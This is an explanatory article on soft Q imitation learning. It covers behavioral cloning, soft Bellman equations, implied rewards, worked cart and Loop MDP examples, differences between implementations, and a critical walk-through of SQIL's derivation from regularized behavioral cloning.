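# Soft Q imitation learning with constant rewards and its relation to regularized behavioral cloning

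## What must a reader know before meeting SQIL?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. This suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of robotic grasping, which a person can demonstrate even though a formula that rewards good grasping is hard to write. Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), which Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) introduced in *SQIL*, trains the agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each of the expert's steps and 0 for each of the agent's.

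### The problem and its vocabulary

The learner starts with demonstrations, which list the states the expert visited and the actions the expert took in them. The learner can also act in the environment and observe the results. It receives no reward signal, cannot query the expert about unfamiliar states, and starts without a model of how actions change the state.

In a simple example, a cart is always either in its lane or on the verge beside it. From either state, it has two actions: steering left, which puts it in the lane, and steering right, which puts it on the verge. The expert starts in the lane and always steers left, so every transition in the demonstrations (a state, an action and the next state) is lane, left, lane.

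The cart and its surroundings form a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each state-action pair, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. In imitation learning, the learner does not know this reward, though the expert may have one in mind. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. The cart example uses γ = 0.9.

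The occupancy of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) π(a|s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies sum to 1. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) includes it, but some other authors leave it out. The expert's occupancy is 1 for steering left in the lane and 0 everywhere else. If another cart steers left nine times in ten in the lane and chooses left or right with equal probability on the verge, its occupancy is about 0.77 for steering left in the lane, 0.09 for steering right in the lane and 0.14 for the two verge pairs together.

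*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds its method on the standard result that occupancies and policies match one to one. Dividing ρ(s,a) by the total occupancy of the state s recovers the policy, but only if the policy visits s. The expert never visits the verge, so the division gives 0/0 there, and even perfect knowledge of the expert's occupancy doesn't determine what the expert would do in that state.

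Many reinforcement learning methods store past transitions in a replay buffer and update the learner on random batches drawn from it. Successive transitions in an episode are nearly alike, and random sampling breaks up that correlation, as the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. But the stored transitions come from older versions of the policy, so the learner must be able to learn from actions that its current policy did not choose, which is called off-policy learning. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives this requirement as the reason for using Q-learning, an off-policy method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. An off-policy update can use transitions from any source, including an expert. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that with neural networks, this is not guaranteed to be harmless when the data come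 from a very different policy.

### Behavioral cloning and how it drifts

Behavioral cloning (BC) sets the environment aside and treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the expert's action as the label. It picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, which means minimizing

ℓ_BC = − Σ log π(a|s), summed over the demonstrated pairs (s,a).

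Behavioral cloning is old and still heavily used. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) describe a field that uses it to train large generative models on large sets of human demonstrations. These models nearly always predict several actions at once, and the researchers find that this helps partly because errors compound less.

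The classic complaint against BC is that its errors compound. Suppose the cloned cart steers wrongly once in a hundred steps, on average, while in the lane. It has no data from the verge, so its behavior there is an incidental result of training. Suppose it always turns to the right there, and that this is the wrong action. The cart then takes about half a wrong action on average over 10 steps, and about 37 over 100 steps. Making the run ten times longer multiplies the mistakes by about 70, because one slip puts the cart in a state where every later action is wrong too.

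*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a general result from earlier work about a policy that disagrees with the expert with probability ε on the states the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the policy's total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, and in some problems the excess does grow with the square of T.

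In their kart-racing experiment, on a track with no barriers, a cloned controller fell off at the same rate however many laps the human expert recorded, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In a Mario game, the clone got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reaches, and retrains on all the data gathered so far. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. But DAgger needs an expert available during training, which the setting here rules out.

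The T² bound does not settle how much of the trouble comes from BC itself. Foster and colleagues show that with the logarithmic loss above, the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with the horizon, provided that the expert is deterministic, the learner's class of policies contains the expert's, and the same parameters serve every time step. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap to the expert, normalized for episode length, did not widen in longer episodes. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) did find strong dependence on the horizon in its control tasks, and suggests that misspecification (a class of policies that cannot represent the expert) is a likelier cause than a shortage of data. That seems a fair way to reconcile the two results, though it relies on comparing different experiments.

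The problem is worse when actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that if an imitator is smooth and deterministic, its error when it acts can be exponentially larger in the horizon than its error on the expert's data, even if the dynamics damp out disturbances. The result applies to every algorithm that learns only from expert data, except when policies are less regular or the demonstrations are spread widely enough. It does not cover learners that can act in the environment, which is one good reason to want such access.

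### Soft Q-functions and the reward they imply

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, and in a fully observed problem some deterministic policy always attains it. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning also rewards randomness. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) write the objective as reward plus the policy's entropy at each visited state, weighted by a temperature α. The resulting policy spreads its choices over all the good ways of doing a task, which makes it a convenient model of human experts, since they rarely do a task the same way twice.

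The soft Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected discounted reward plus future policy entropy after taking action a in state s. The soft value, V(s), summarizes a state before the agent has chosen an action. For the optimal policy three equations tie them together:

V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

The last equation is the soft Bellman equation, where the expectation is over next states s′. In the middle equation, the policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), and V supplies the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. As α falls to 0, the soft value approaches the largest Q in the state, and the soft Bellman equation becomes the ordinary one. With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral that practical methods approximate because it is usually too hard to compute exactly.

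Suppose two actions have Q-values of 3 and 0. The policy takes the better one 95 percent of the time at temperature 1, but only 73 percent of the time at temperature 3. Dividing all rewards by α and keeping the temperature at 1 gives the same policy as setting the temperature to α, so all formulas from here on use α = 1 without loss of generality.

BC fits into this notation easily. Since log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), a learner can represent its policy by a soft Q-function and minimize

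ℓ_BC = − Σ (Q(s,a) − V(s)), again over the demonstrated pairs.

Adding a constant to every Q-value in one state raises V there by the same constant and leaves this loss unchanged. BC therefore constrains only the differences between actions' Q-values, and only in demonstrated states. Q-values in other states depend on how the network generalizes.

One can also read the soft Bellman equation backwards. Moving the reward to one side gives the implied reward:

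r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

An algorithm usually starts with a reward and solves for Q, but this formula starts with Q and returns r_Q, the reward for which that Q is optimal. It works for any Q in a problem with finitely many states and actions. By construction, Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation for r_Q. When γ is below 1, that equation has exactly one solution for each reward, because each application of its right-hand side brings two candidate Q-functions closer together. Q must therefore be the optimal soft Q-function for r_Q. Garg and colleagues prove that there is a one-to-one correspondence between Q-functions and rewards.

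If BC gives the cart a Q of 3 for steering left in the lane and 0 for every other state-action pair, the soft values are 3.05 in the lane and 0.69 on the verge.

| State | Action | Next state | Q | γV(next state) | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Left | Lane | 3 | 2.74 | 0.26 |
| Lane | Right | Verge | 0 | 0.62 | −0.62 |
| Verge | Left | Lane | 0 | 2.74 | −2.74 |
| Verge | Right | Verge | 0 | 0.62 | −0.62 |

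This Q fits the demonstrations well, since the cart steers left in the lane 95 percent of the time. On the verge, it chooses each action half the time. The third row gives the reward that would make this even split optimal, which is an unintended fine of 2.74 for going back to the lane, large enough to cancel the advantage of being there. Adding 10 to both Q-values on the verge changes neither the policy nor the BC loss, but it raises the implied reward for returning to the lane from −2.74 to 7.26.

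Reddy and colleagues write that the BC loss does not in general produce a valid soft Q-function, meaning one that satisfies the soft Bellman equation for some reward. Taken literally, this is too strong, since r_Q is always such a reward unless the form of the reward is restricted. But the objection still identifies a serious problem. The BC loss does not include the next state, so it carries no information about where actions lead, and away from the demonstrations both Q and the reward it implies can be arbitrary. The implied reward does include the next state. A learner that does not know the dynamics cannot compute the expectation in the formula, but it can substitute the soft value of the state that actually followed, which requires only recorded transitions.

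### Learning a reward from the expert

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which the expert does better than other policies, then trains an agent on it. Many of its algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward. Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) avoids that inner loop by alternately training two networks, a discriminator and a policy. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates whether a state-action pair came from the agent or the expert. The policy takes a small reinforcement learning step towards pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert. If the discriminator can do no better than guess, the agent's occupancy matches the expert's. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL reached expert performance with every number of demonstrations tested, while BC never got past 60 percent. However, each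 network's target moves whenever the other one learns. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), which describes a variant of GAIL, recommends a discriminator about twice the size of the policy network, trained with a large learning rate (the size of each update) that decays slowly, because the discriminator must keep adapting to the policy's changing data. It also reports that without added noise the discriminator could always tell agent from expert. Ho and Ermon had to cap the size of each policy step to keep noisy gradients from ruining the policy, and their agents needed about as much practice in the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. Garg and colleagues add that methods of this family are sensitive to hyperparameters and minor implementation details.

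## How does SQIL work, step by step?

SQIL uses soft Q-learning but replaces the reward with two fixed labels, 1 for the expert's transitions and 0 for the agent's. Reddy and colleagues summarize these as a reward of 1 for matching the demonstrated action in a demonstrated state and 0 for all other behavior. The algorithm is cruder than this summary, because the agent's transitions get 0 even when it takes exactly the expert's action in exactly the expert's state.

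### The algorithm and its loss

The learner holds a neural network for Q and two sets of transitions. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Put the demonstrations in the first set, D_demo, with reward 1. Leave the second set, D_samp, empty.
2. Draw equal numbers of transitions from the two sets and take one gradient step on the loss below.
3. Choose an action in the current state by sampling from the soft policy, π(a|s) ∝ exp Q(s,a).
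4. Observe the next state and add the transition to D_samp with reward 0.
5. Repeat from step 2 until Q stops changing.

The loss adds up two squared soft Bellman errors:

L = δ²(D_demo, 1) + λ δ²(D_samp, 0)

δ²(D, r) = average over (s,a,s′) in D of [Q(s,a) − (r + γV(s′))]²

Q(s,a) − γV(s′) is the implied reward for a single observed transition. The first term pulls it towards 1 on the expert's transitions, and the second pulls it towards 0 on the agent's. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. Reddy and colleagues call λ = 1 a good default and used it in most of their experiments, but they set it to 0.01 for a car-racing game and 0.000001 for a lunar-landing game.

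SQIL doesn't require a pre-trained policy, and Reddy and colleagues did not use one. As usual, they let the buffer discard old agent transitions when it filled up, but they never deleted demonstrations. An earlier method, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), also starts by filling a replay buffer with demonstrations. Unlike SQIL, which needs only the constant reward labels, DQfD is a reinforcement learning method that needs the task's real reward. The researchers credit part of the idea for SQIL to the film *Blade Runner*, in which a manufacturer implants memories in androids to make them easier to control.

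The demonstrations work rather like implanted memories. Half of the transitions in every batch have a reward of 1, even when the agent starts out so poor that it would take thousands of episodes to find the expert's behavior by chance.

### How value reaches unfamiliar states

Every mistake gets the same reward of 0, so the agent can't learn from the reward alone which of two undemonstrated actions is better. It learns this from the γV(s′) term in the target.

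In the cart example, suppose γ = 0.9 and every Q starts at 0. To keep the arithmetic short, V is the largest Q in a state (a hard maximum) instead of the soft value, and the reward for steering left in the lane stays at 1. After one round of updates, steering left in the lane has a Q of 1 and every other Q is still 0. In the second round, the Q for steering left from the verge rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because that action leads to the lane. Steering right from the verge keeps the cart there, so its Q stays at 0. After many rounds, steering left has a Q of 10 in the lane and 9 on the verge, while steering right has a Q of 8.1 in both places.

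BC gave the cart's actions on the verge equal values, which implied a reward of −2.74 for going back to the lane. SQIL pushes that implied reward to 0, so going back becomes the better choice. The same happens further out, where a state k steps from the lane is worth 0.9^k × 10, so the agent prefers the shortest way back.

Value can only propagate along transitions the learner has seen, so the agent's own experience matters even though its reward is always 0. The agent has to try steering left on the verge at least once. In a continuous state space, the agent will almost never land exactly on a demonstrated state. Reddy and colleagues point out that it need not do so to receive reward, because the demonstrations are in the buffer anyway. But value can only pass from the demonstrated states to the ones the agent does reach if the network gives similar Q-values to similar states. If the network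 generalizes badly, the value will not reach the states where the agent needs it.

If we replace the hard maximum with the soft value at temperature 1, and the demonstrated step is still worth 1, the cart steers left only 84 percent of the time in the lane and 67 percent on the verge. A slip loses it little more than one step's reward, which is small next to the entropy bonus. A state with two actions and no way back to the demonstrations would still have a soft value of 6.9 from entropy alone. How reliably the cart steers left depends on the size of the reward relative to the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, it does so more than 99.9 percent of the time in both states.

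### The effective reward

As the agent improves, more of its transitions match the expert's, but each still enters the buffer with a reward of 0. The same state-action pair can then appear in the training data with two different rewards. Garg and colleagues describe SQIL's reward as stochastic because it depends on whether the sample came from the expert or the agent.

What Q does the loss favor for such a pair? Let d_E be the frequency of the pair (s,a) in the demonstrations and d_agent its frequency in the agent's transitions. These are plain sampling frequencies, without the discounting in the definition of occupancy. Write v for γE[V(s′)], the discounted expected soft value of the next state, which is the same for both sources because the environment is the same. If the learner holds v fixed, the part of the loss that depends on Q(s,a) is

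d_E (Q − 1 − v)² + λ d_agent (Q − v)²

plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

d_E (Q − 1 − v) + λ d_agent (Q − v) = 0

and therefore

Q − v = d_E / (d_E + λ d_agent).

The left side is the implied reward. The right side is the effective reward, which is the pair's average label with agent samples weighted by λ. The result is exact when the learner can set each Q-value separately, as in a table. In a neural network, the Q-values share weights, so fitting one pair more closely can worsen the fit for others.

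The effective reward is 1 for a demonstrated pair that the agent never tries and 0 for a pair that appears only in the agent's data. When the agent matches the expert, d_agent equals d_E and the effective reward is 1/(1 + λ). This is 0.5 at the default λ of 1 and 0.99 at the λ of 0.01 used for the car-racing game. With the λ used for the lunar-landing game, it stays close to 1.

Balanced sampling keeps the effective reward from falling further. Suppose the learner drew its batches at random from a single pool of 1,000 expert transitions and 99,000 agent transitions. If the agent had matched the expert throughout, a demonstrated pair would carry the label 1 in one draw out of 100, so its effective reward would be 0.01. As the agent collected more transitions, this reward would approach zero. Drawing half of each batch from each source removes this dependence on the size of the buffer.

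The effective reward for mimicking the expert approaches 1/(1 + λ) as the agent's behavior and the expert's converge, from above for state-action pairs the agent neglects and from below for pairs it overuses. Reddy and colleagues write that balancing keeps this reward at or above 1/(1 + λ), but that is true only of pairs the agent visits no more often than the expert does. At λ = 1, an agent that repeats a demonstrated pair three times as often as the expert gets an effective reward of 0.25 for it.

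The researchers found that the decay did no damage as long as they stopped training once the loss had settled at its minimum, but they illustrate this with training curves from only two random seeds, which is thin evidence. Garg and colleagues expect the source-dependent label to cause numerical instability near convergence. Other methods need similar maintenance. GAIL and a related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, also balance expert and agent examples when training their discriminators, and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning also tends to need early stopping.

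### A worked example: the Loop MDP

Garg and colleagues tested SQIL on a tiny problem called the Loop MDP, which they adapted from Ross and Bagnell. An episode lasts 100 steps, and each step earns a score of 1 or 0 that the learner does not see. From the starting state s0, the action a1 leads to s1 or s2 with equal probability. From s2, a1 leads back to s1. The expert's single demonstration goes from s0 to s1 and never enters s2.

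The rest of the calculation relies on some assumptions, chosen to agree with the published scores:

- In s1, action a2 stays there and scores 1, while a1 leads to s2 and scores 0.
- In s2, a1 scores 1, while a2 stays there and scores 0.
- In s0, a1 scores 1, while a2 leads to s2 and scores 0.

The demonstration then consists of a1 once, followed by a2 ninety-nine times. A cloned policy that repeats the expert's usual action in s2 will choose a2 and stay stuck. Half of its episodes go straight to s1 and score 100. The other half score 1 for the first step and nothing after that, so the average is 50.5. Garg and colleagues measured 54 ± 5 for BC over five random seeds.

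The score of 54 depends on the clone learning the wrong action in s2. If it chose at random there, it would escape after two tries on average and score about 99.5.

This SQIL example uses λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and a hard maximum, and ignores the time limit. It assumes that the agent has tried every action and now behaves well. The pair (s1, a2) makes up 99 percent of the demonstration. It makes up 98.5 percent of the agent's transitions, because half of the agent's episodes spend one step in s2. The pair's effective reward is therefore 0.99/(0.99 + 0.985), or about 0.5.

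| State | Action | Next state | Effective reward | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a2 | s1 | 0.5 | 5.00 |
| s1 | a1 | s2 | 0 | 4.05 |
| s2 | a1 | s1 | 0 | 4.50 |
| s2 | a2 | s2 | 0 | 4.05 |

Staying in s1 is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Going back from s2 is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and waiting one more step multiplies that by another 0.9, so the agent returns at once. Neither action in s2 has a reward of its own, so this preference comes entirely from the value of s1. In s0, a1 also has the higher value, since it has a positive label and sometimes leads directly to s1. Every step then scores 1, for a total of 100. Garg and colleagues report this score for SQIL, with no variation between seeds, and their own method, IQ-Learn, also scored 100.

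With a hard maximum, the falling reward doesn't change which actions are best here. If the effective reward had stayed at 1, every Q in the table would simply be twice as large. But with a soft policy at temperature 1, under the same assumptions, the agent would settle at a score of roughly 70, because it would often leave s1 or linger in s2 by chance. A perfect 100 therefore suggests that the experiment used a low temperature or had the agent always take the action with the highest Q.

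### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, Reddy and colleagues switch to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that trains a second network, the actor, to choose actions. To estimate the soft value of the next state, the learner samples an action a′ from the actor and computes

V(s′) ≈ Q(s′,a′) − log π(a′|s′).

SQIL uses this estimate in the same squared errors, with the same labels and half-and-half batches. It then adjusts the actor to maximize the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s), and repeats.

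An identity in Garg and colleagues' appendix shows why this works. The average of Q − log π over the actor's actions equals the exact soft value minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actor and the soft policy for Q. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. Improving the actor therefore moves it towards the soft policy and corrects the value estimate, which on average is too low until the actor matches that policy. Reddy and colleagues ran this version on two simulated bodies, a humanoid with 17 degrees of freedom and a running "half-cheetah" with 6. They made the policies deterministic when measuring performance, which removes the randomness that the entropy bonus encourages during training.

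### How implementations differ

Implementations of SQIL differ. The open-source Python library imitation builds its version on a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses the ordinary hard maximum. According to its documentation, the word "soft" could therefore be misleading, and the method works only with discrete actions. In the source code, however, DQN is only the default, and a user can pass in another off-policy algorithm. The code fixes the labels at 1 and 0, splits each batch in half and has no setting for λ, so it always runs with λ = 1. Repeating the lunar-landing experiment, which used a tiny λ, would require changing the code.

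DI-engine, another open-source library, does use the soft value, with an adjustable temperature. Its agent usually samples from the soft policy but sometimes picks an action uniformly at random, which adds exploration that Algorithm 1 does not include. DI-engine also obtains its demonstrations by running a trained model during learning. The documentation's example, the pole-balancing task CartPole, leaves the rewards on these demonstrations unchanged. This is harmless in CartPole, where the reward is already 1 at every step, but in most other tasks it would give the learner the true reward. The documentation describes the implementation as limited to discrete actions for now, but this seems out of date because the code reference *ding.policy.sac* includes a SQIL version of SAC for continuous actions.

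A forum thread on the competition site AIcrowd, *"Baseline PFRL SQIL" dose not use Soft Q Learning*, describes a third variant. A user could not find soft Q-learning in a SQIL baseline. According to the reply, the program was a modified DQN that included the soft value in its target and had no temperature setting. It handled continuous actions by clustering them and treating each cluster as one discrete action.

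Algorithm 1 and DI-engine also compute the gradient differently. Algorithm 1 differentiates the whole squared error, including V(s′), and the derivation of SQIL from behavioral cloning depends on this. DI-engine treats the target as a constant and differentiates only Q(s,a), as Q-learning programs usually do. With a tabular Q-function and deterministic transitions, both approaches have the same solution. When transitions are random, differentiating through V(s′) also penalizes actions whose outcomes vary in value, so the two approaches can learn different Q-functions from the same data.

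## In what sense is SQIL regularized behavioral cloning?

Reddy and colleagues derived SQIL's reward labels of 1 and 0 by adding a penalty on the implied reward to the behavioral cloning (BC) loss and rearranging the terms. They took the idea of the penalty from earlier work on classification. The rearrangement relies on conditions that common implementations of SQIL do not meet.

### A classifier with a penalty on rewards

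In *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013), Piot, Geist and Pietquin studied when an imitator benefits from estimating the expert's reward instead of copying its actions. They compared a classifier with two inverse reinforcement learning methods on 100 randomly generated decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states. The classifier learned a score for every action in every state and chose the action with the highest score.

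When every state-action pair had its own random reward, the classifier outperformed the inverse methods as the demonstrations grew longer. It did somewhat worse when at most one pair in 50 had a reward, and the inverse methods did better than it when the reward depended only on the state. The proposed explanation, which was not proved, is that when rewards are everywhere, a wrong action loses little because similar rewards lie ahead. When rewards are rare, a wrong action can lead away from them, and a classifier ignores where actions lead. The comparison also favored the inverse methods somewhat, because they used full knowledge of the dynamics to turn their estimated rewards into policies.

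Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, then gave the classifier some information about where actions lead. Their algorithm, RCAL, learns a score function q by minimizing

average over demonstrations of [max_a (q(s,a) + l(s,a)) − q(s,a_E)] + λ × average over all transitions of |q(s,a) − γ max_a′ q(s′,a′)|

The expert's action is a_E, and the margin l is 0 for that action and 1 for every other. The first average reaches zero only when the expert's action scores at least 1 higher than every other action in every demonstrated state. The second average treats q as an ordinary Q-function, so the quantity between the bars is the implied reward, computed with a hard maximum instead of the soft value. The penalty reflects the assumption that the expert's true reward is sparse, meaning zero for most state-action pairs.

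RCAL cannot act in the environment and learns from a fixed set of transitions, which may include some from other policies as well as the expert's. In a simulator of a busy three-lane highway, RCAL with five demonstrations and λ = 0.1 did better than the same classifier without the penalty (λ = 0). Adding 100 ten-step trajectories of random driving made the gap much larger. On random problems in which a tenth of the states carried a reward, the penalty helped slightly with expert data alone and clearly with random transitions added.

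Those results support the penalty, but only on problems with sparse rewards, which the method assumes. The comparison with λ = 0 is the most informative. RCAL also beat two inverse methods when the data came only from the expert, but these had to pass their rewards to a separate solver, which often failed to converge on so little data. RCAL's loss is not convex, so training may stop short of the best solution.

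Imitation learning research continued to use the idea of deriving a reward from a Q-function after RCAL. *RIZE* (2025) credits the idea to 2014 work by Piot and co-authors when describing how IQ-Learn represents rewards.

### The RBC loss

Three changes turn RCAL's loss into the one that Reddy and colleagues use. Replacing the hard maximum with the soft value and dropping the margin turns the classification part into V(s) − Q(s,a_E), which is the BC loss. They also square the implied reward instead of taking its absolute value, and they let the learner collect its own transitions during training. The result is regularized behavioral cloning (RBC):

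ℓ_RBC = ℓ_BC + λ δ²(D_demo ∪ D_samp, 0)

The penalty has a target of 0 on all transitions, including the expert's. Reddy and colleagues chose 0 because the learner doesn't know the true reward.

They first considered penalizing the size of the Q-values, as Piot and colleagues' 2013 classifier did. In an unfamiliar state, that penalty pulls all Q-values towards zero, so the agent chooses at random. A penalty on the implied reward instead ties each Q-value to the value of the next state. In the cart example, this makes returning to the lane attractive, as in SQIL.

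So far, nothing has a reward of 1. The label comes from the BC loss.

### The derivation, line by line

Take one demonstration, s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_T, and write Q_t for Q(s_t,a_t), V_t for V(s_t), and r_t = Q_t − γV_{t+1} for the implied reward of step t. The first move is to subtract γV_{t+1} from the BC loss and add it back:

−(Q_t − V_t) = −(Q_t − γV_{t+1}) + (V_t − γV_{t+1}) = −r_t + (V_t − γV_{t+1})

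With the cart's Q-values from BC, the left side is 0.05. On the right, −r_t is −0.26 and the difference in values is 0.31, which also add up to 0.05.

The term −r_t rewards the learner for making the implied reward of a demonstrated step as large as possible. The penalty limits this. If λ_demo is the weight of the penalty on demonstrated transitions, completing the square gives

λ_demo r_t² − r_t = λ_demo (r_t − 1/(2λ_demo))² − 1/(4λ_demo)

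The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect learning. The cloning term raises the target on demonstration transitions from 0 to 1/(2λ_demo). The agent's own transitions have no cloning term, so their target stays at 0.

What remains is the sum of V_t − γV_{t+1} along the demonstration. If γ = 1, each value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(V_0 − V_1) + (V_1 − V_2) + … + (V_{T−1} − V_T) = V_0 − V_T

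If the episode ends in a state whose value is fixed at zero, only V_0 is left. Putting the pieces together, and writing λ_samp for the weight on the agent's transitions,

ℓ_RBC = λ_demo Σ_demo (r_t − 1/(2λ_demo))² + λ_samp Σ_samp r_t² + Σ V(s_0) + constant

where the third sum has one term per demonstration. The first two sums are SQIL's loss, apart from the choice of constants. Reddy and colleagues state the result for gradients, but under these assumptions it holds for the losses themselves.

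The initial state's value has a plus sign in the RBC loss, so RBC pushes it down and SQIL doesn't. An early version of the SQIL paper, subtitled *Imitation Learning via Regularized Behavioral Cloning*, defined SQIL's loss as the RBC loss minus the values of the initial states. Its appendix gives the final value V_T the wrong sign, but this doesn't affect the result because V_T is constant.

### Why the square matters

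The constant reward depends on squaring the penalty. If RBC had kept RCAL's absolute value, each demonstrated step would contribute −r_t + λ_demo|r_t| to the loss, and there would be no square to complete. These two terms are minimized at r_t = 0 when λ_demo is above 1. If λ_demo is below 1, they keep falling as r_t grows, and only the value terms in the rest of the loss can limit r_t. No value of λ_demo makes the two terms favor a particular positive reward such as 1, so SQIL's labels do not follow from RCAL's penalty. Neither paper works through this case.

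The two penalties also correspond to different assumptions about the reward. RCAL's absolute-value penalty acts as a sparsity prior, a preference for rewards that are zero almost everywhere. DI-engine's documentation describes the RBC penalty this way, but that penalty is squared. Suppose the rewards over ten steps add up to 10. The sum of absolute values is 10 whether one step has all of the reward or each step has 1, whereas the sum of squares is 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. The squared penalty therefore favors many small rewards over a few large ones. It is a shrinkage penalty, which makes rewards smaller without setting them to exactly zero.

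SQIL gives every demonstrated step the same target, a reward of 1, even if the expert's only true reward comes at the goal. The word "sparse" in the SQIL paper's published subtitle, *Imitation Learning via Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards*, fits in a different sense, since SQIL gives no reward outside the demonstrations.

Random transitions further weaken the link to sparsity, even for RCAL. The learner penalizes the implied reward of each observed transition separately. Piot and colleagues note that, with enough data, this penalty is at least as large as the penalty on the true implied reward, and they consider it a stronger criterion. But the extra penalty applies to actions whose outcomes vary in value, even if their implied reward averages zero. With a squared penalty, the excess is γ² times the variance of the next state's value.

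### What happens when γ is below 1?

The cancellation along the demonstration requires γ = 1, which is awkward. Reddy and colleagues assume an infinite horizon, where undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity. They also give a final state the value r_abs/(1 − γ), where r_abs is a constant reward for staying there, and this value is undefined at γ = 1. Their experiments use r_abs = 0, so treating the final value as zero is a reasonable convention, and DI-engine's code does the same by dropping the next state's value whenever an episode ends. But if a demonstration stops at a time limit in an ordinary state, V_T is not a constant, and −γV_T stays in the loss.

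With γ below 1 and a final value of zero, the terms left over are

V_0 + (1 − γ)(V_1 + V_2 + … + V_{T−1})

The factor 1 − γ multiplies a long sum, so the later terms can add up to more than V_0 even when the factor is small. If all the values are about equal, the later terms in a 1,000-step demonstration at γ = 0.99 add up to about ten times V_0. In that case, most of the difference between RBC and SQIL comes from states that the published formula leaves out.

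There is a simple repair, though Reddy and colleagues do not use it. If both the BC loss and the penalty weight the demonstrated step t by γ^t, the sum becomes

(V_0 − γV_1) + γ(V_1 − γV_2) + γ²(V_2 − γV_3) + … = V_0 − γ^T V_T

and the cancellation works for any γ. The price is that late steps count for very little. At γ = 0.99, step 500 of a demonstration has less than 1 percent of the weight of the first step, whereas SQIL draws all demonstrated transitions with equal probability. The definition of occupancy already contains this weighting, which is why V(s_0) reappears in inverse reinforcement learning.

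### Holding the target fixed

The derivation also requires the learner to differentiate V(s′). DI-engine and most other Q-learning programs instead hold the target fixed, which changes what the update leaves out of RBC.

The BC loss contains +V_t for every demonstrated state. Since V_t is the log of a sum of exponentials of the Q-values, its gradient is the average of their gradients, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Lowering V_t therefore mainly lowers the Q-values of actions the policy currently favors, while the −Q_t term raises the Q-value of the expert's action. Together, the two terms teach the policy to imitate the expert by raising the Q-value of the expert's action relative to the others.

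SQIL's squared error has no V_t term for the current state, but expanding it gives −r_t = −Q_t + γV_{t+1}, which contains the next state's value. Each demonstrated state except the first is the next state of the previous step, so the previous step's term pushes its value down. The first state has no previous step, which is why V(s_0) is missing. If an implementation holds the target fixed, it discards the gradient of V_{t+1} and therefore the downward push on the value of every state after the first.

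The table compares the weights on the gradient of V in these linear terms. It leaves out the gradient of λ_demo r_t², which is the same for RBC and SQIL if both treat the target the same way.

| Demonstrated state | BC term in RBC | SQIL, whole error differentiated | SQIL, target held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, s_0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Later, s_1 to s_{T−1} | 1 | γ | 0 |

Subtracting either SQIL column from the BC column gives the terms SQIL leaves out. When the whole error is differentiated, these are the values V of the demonstrated states, weighted by 1 for the first state and 1 − γ for each later one, as before. When the target is held fixed, every state has weight 1, whatever the value of γ, and discounting the steps does not fix this. Reddy and colleagues do not discuss the fixed-target case, although SQIL is usually implemented that way.

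The fixed-target version raises the value of an action without directly lowering the others. This does not make it a bad algorithm, since ordinary Q-learning does the same and relies on experience to correct the other values. But it does make the connection to cloning much weaker than the derivation suggests.

### Constants hidden by "proportional"

Reddy and colleagues write that the two gradients are proportional, once the initial-value term is accounted for. Even when all the cancellations work, that is true only for matching constants. For the target 1/(2λ_demo) to equal SQIL's label of 1, λ_demo must be 0.5. Multiplying the RBC loss by 2 then gives

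Σ_demo (r_t − 1)² + 2λ_samp Σ_samp r_t² + 2 Σ V(s_0)

plus a constant. If RBC uses the same weight of 0.5 for the agent's transitions, these also get a weight of 1, which agrees with SQIL's default λ when the two sets are the same size.

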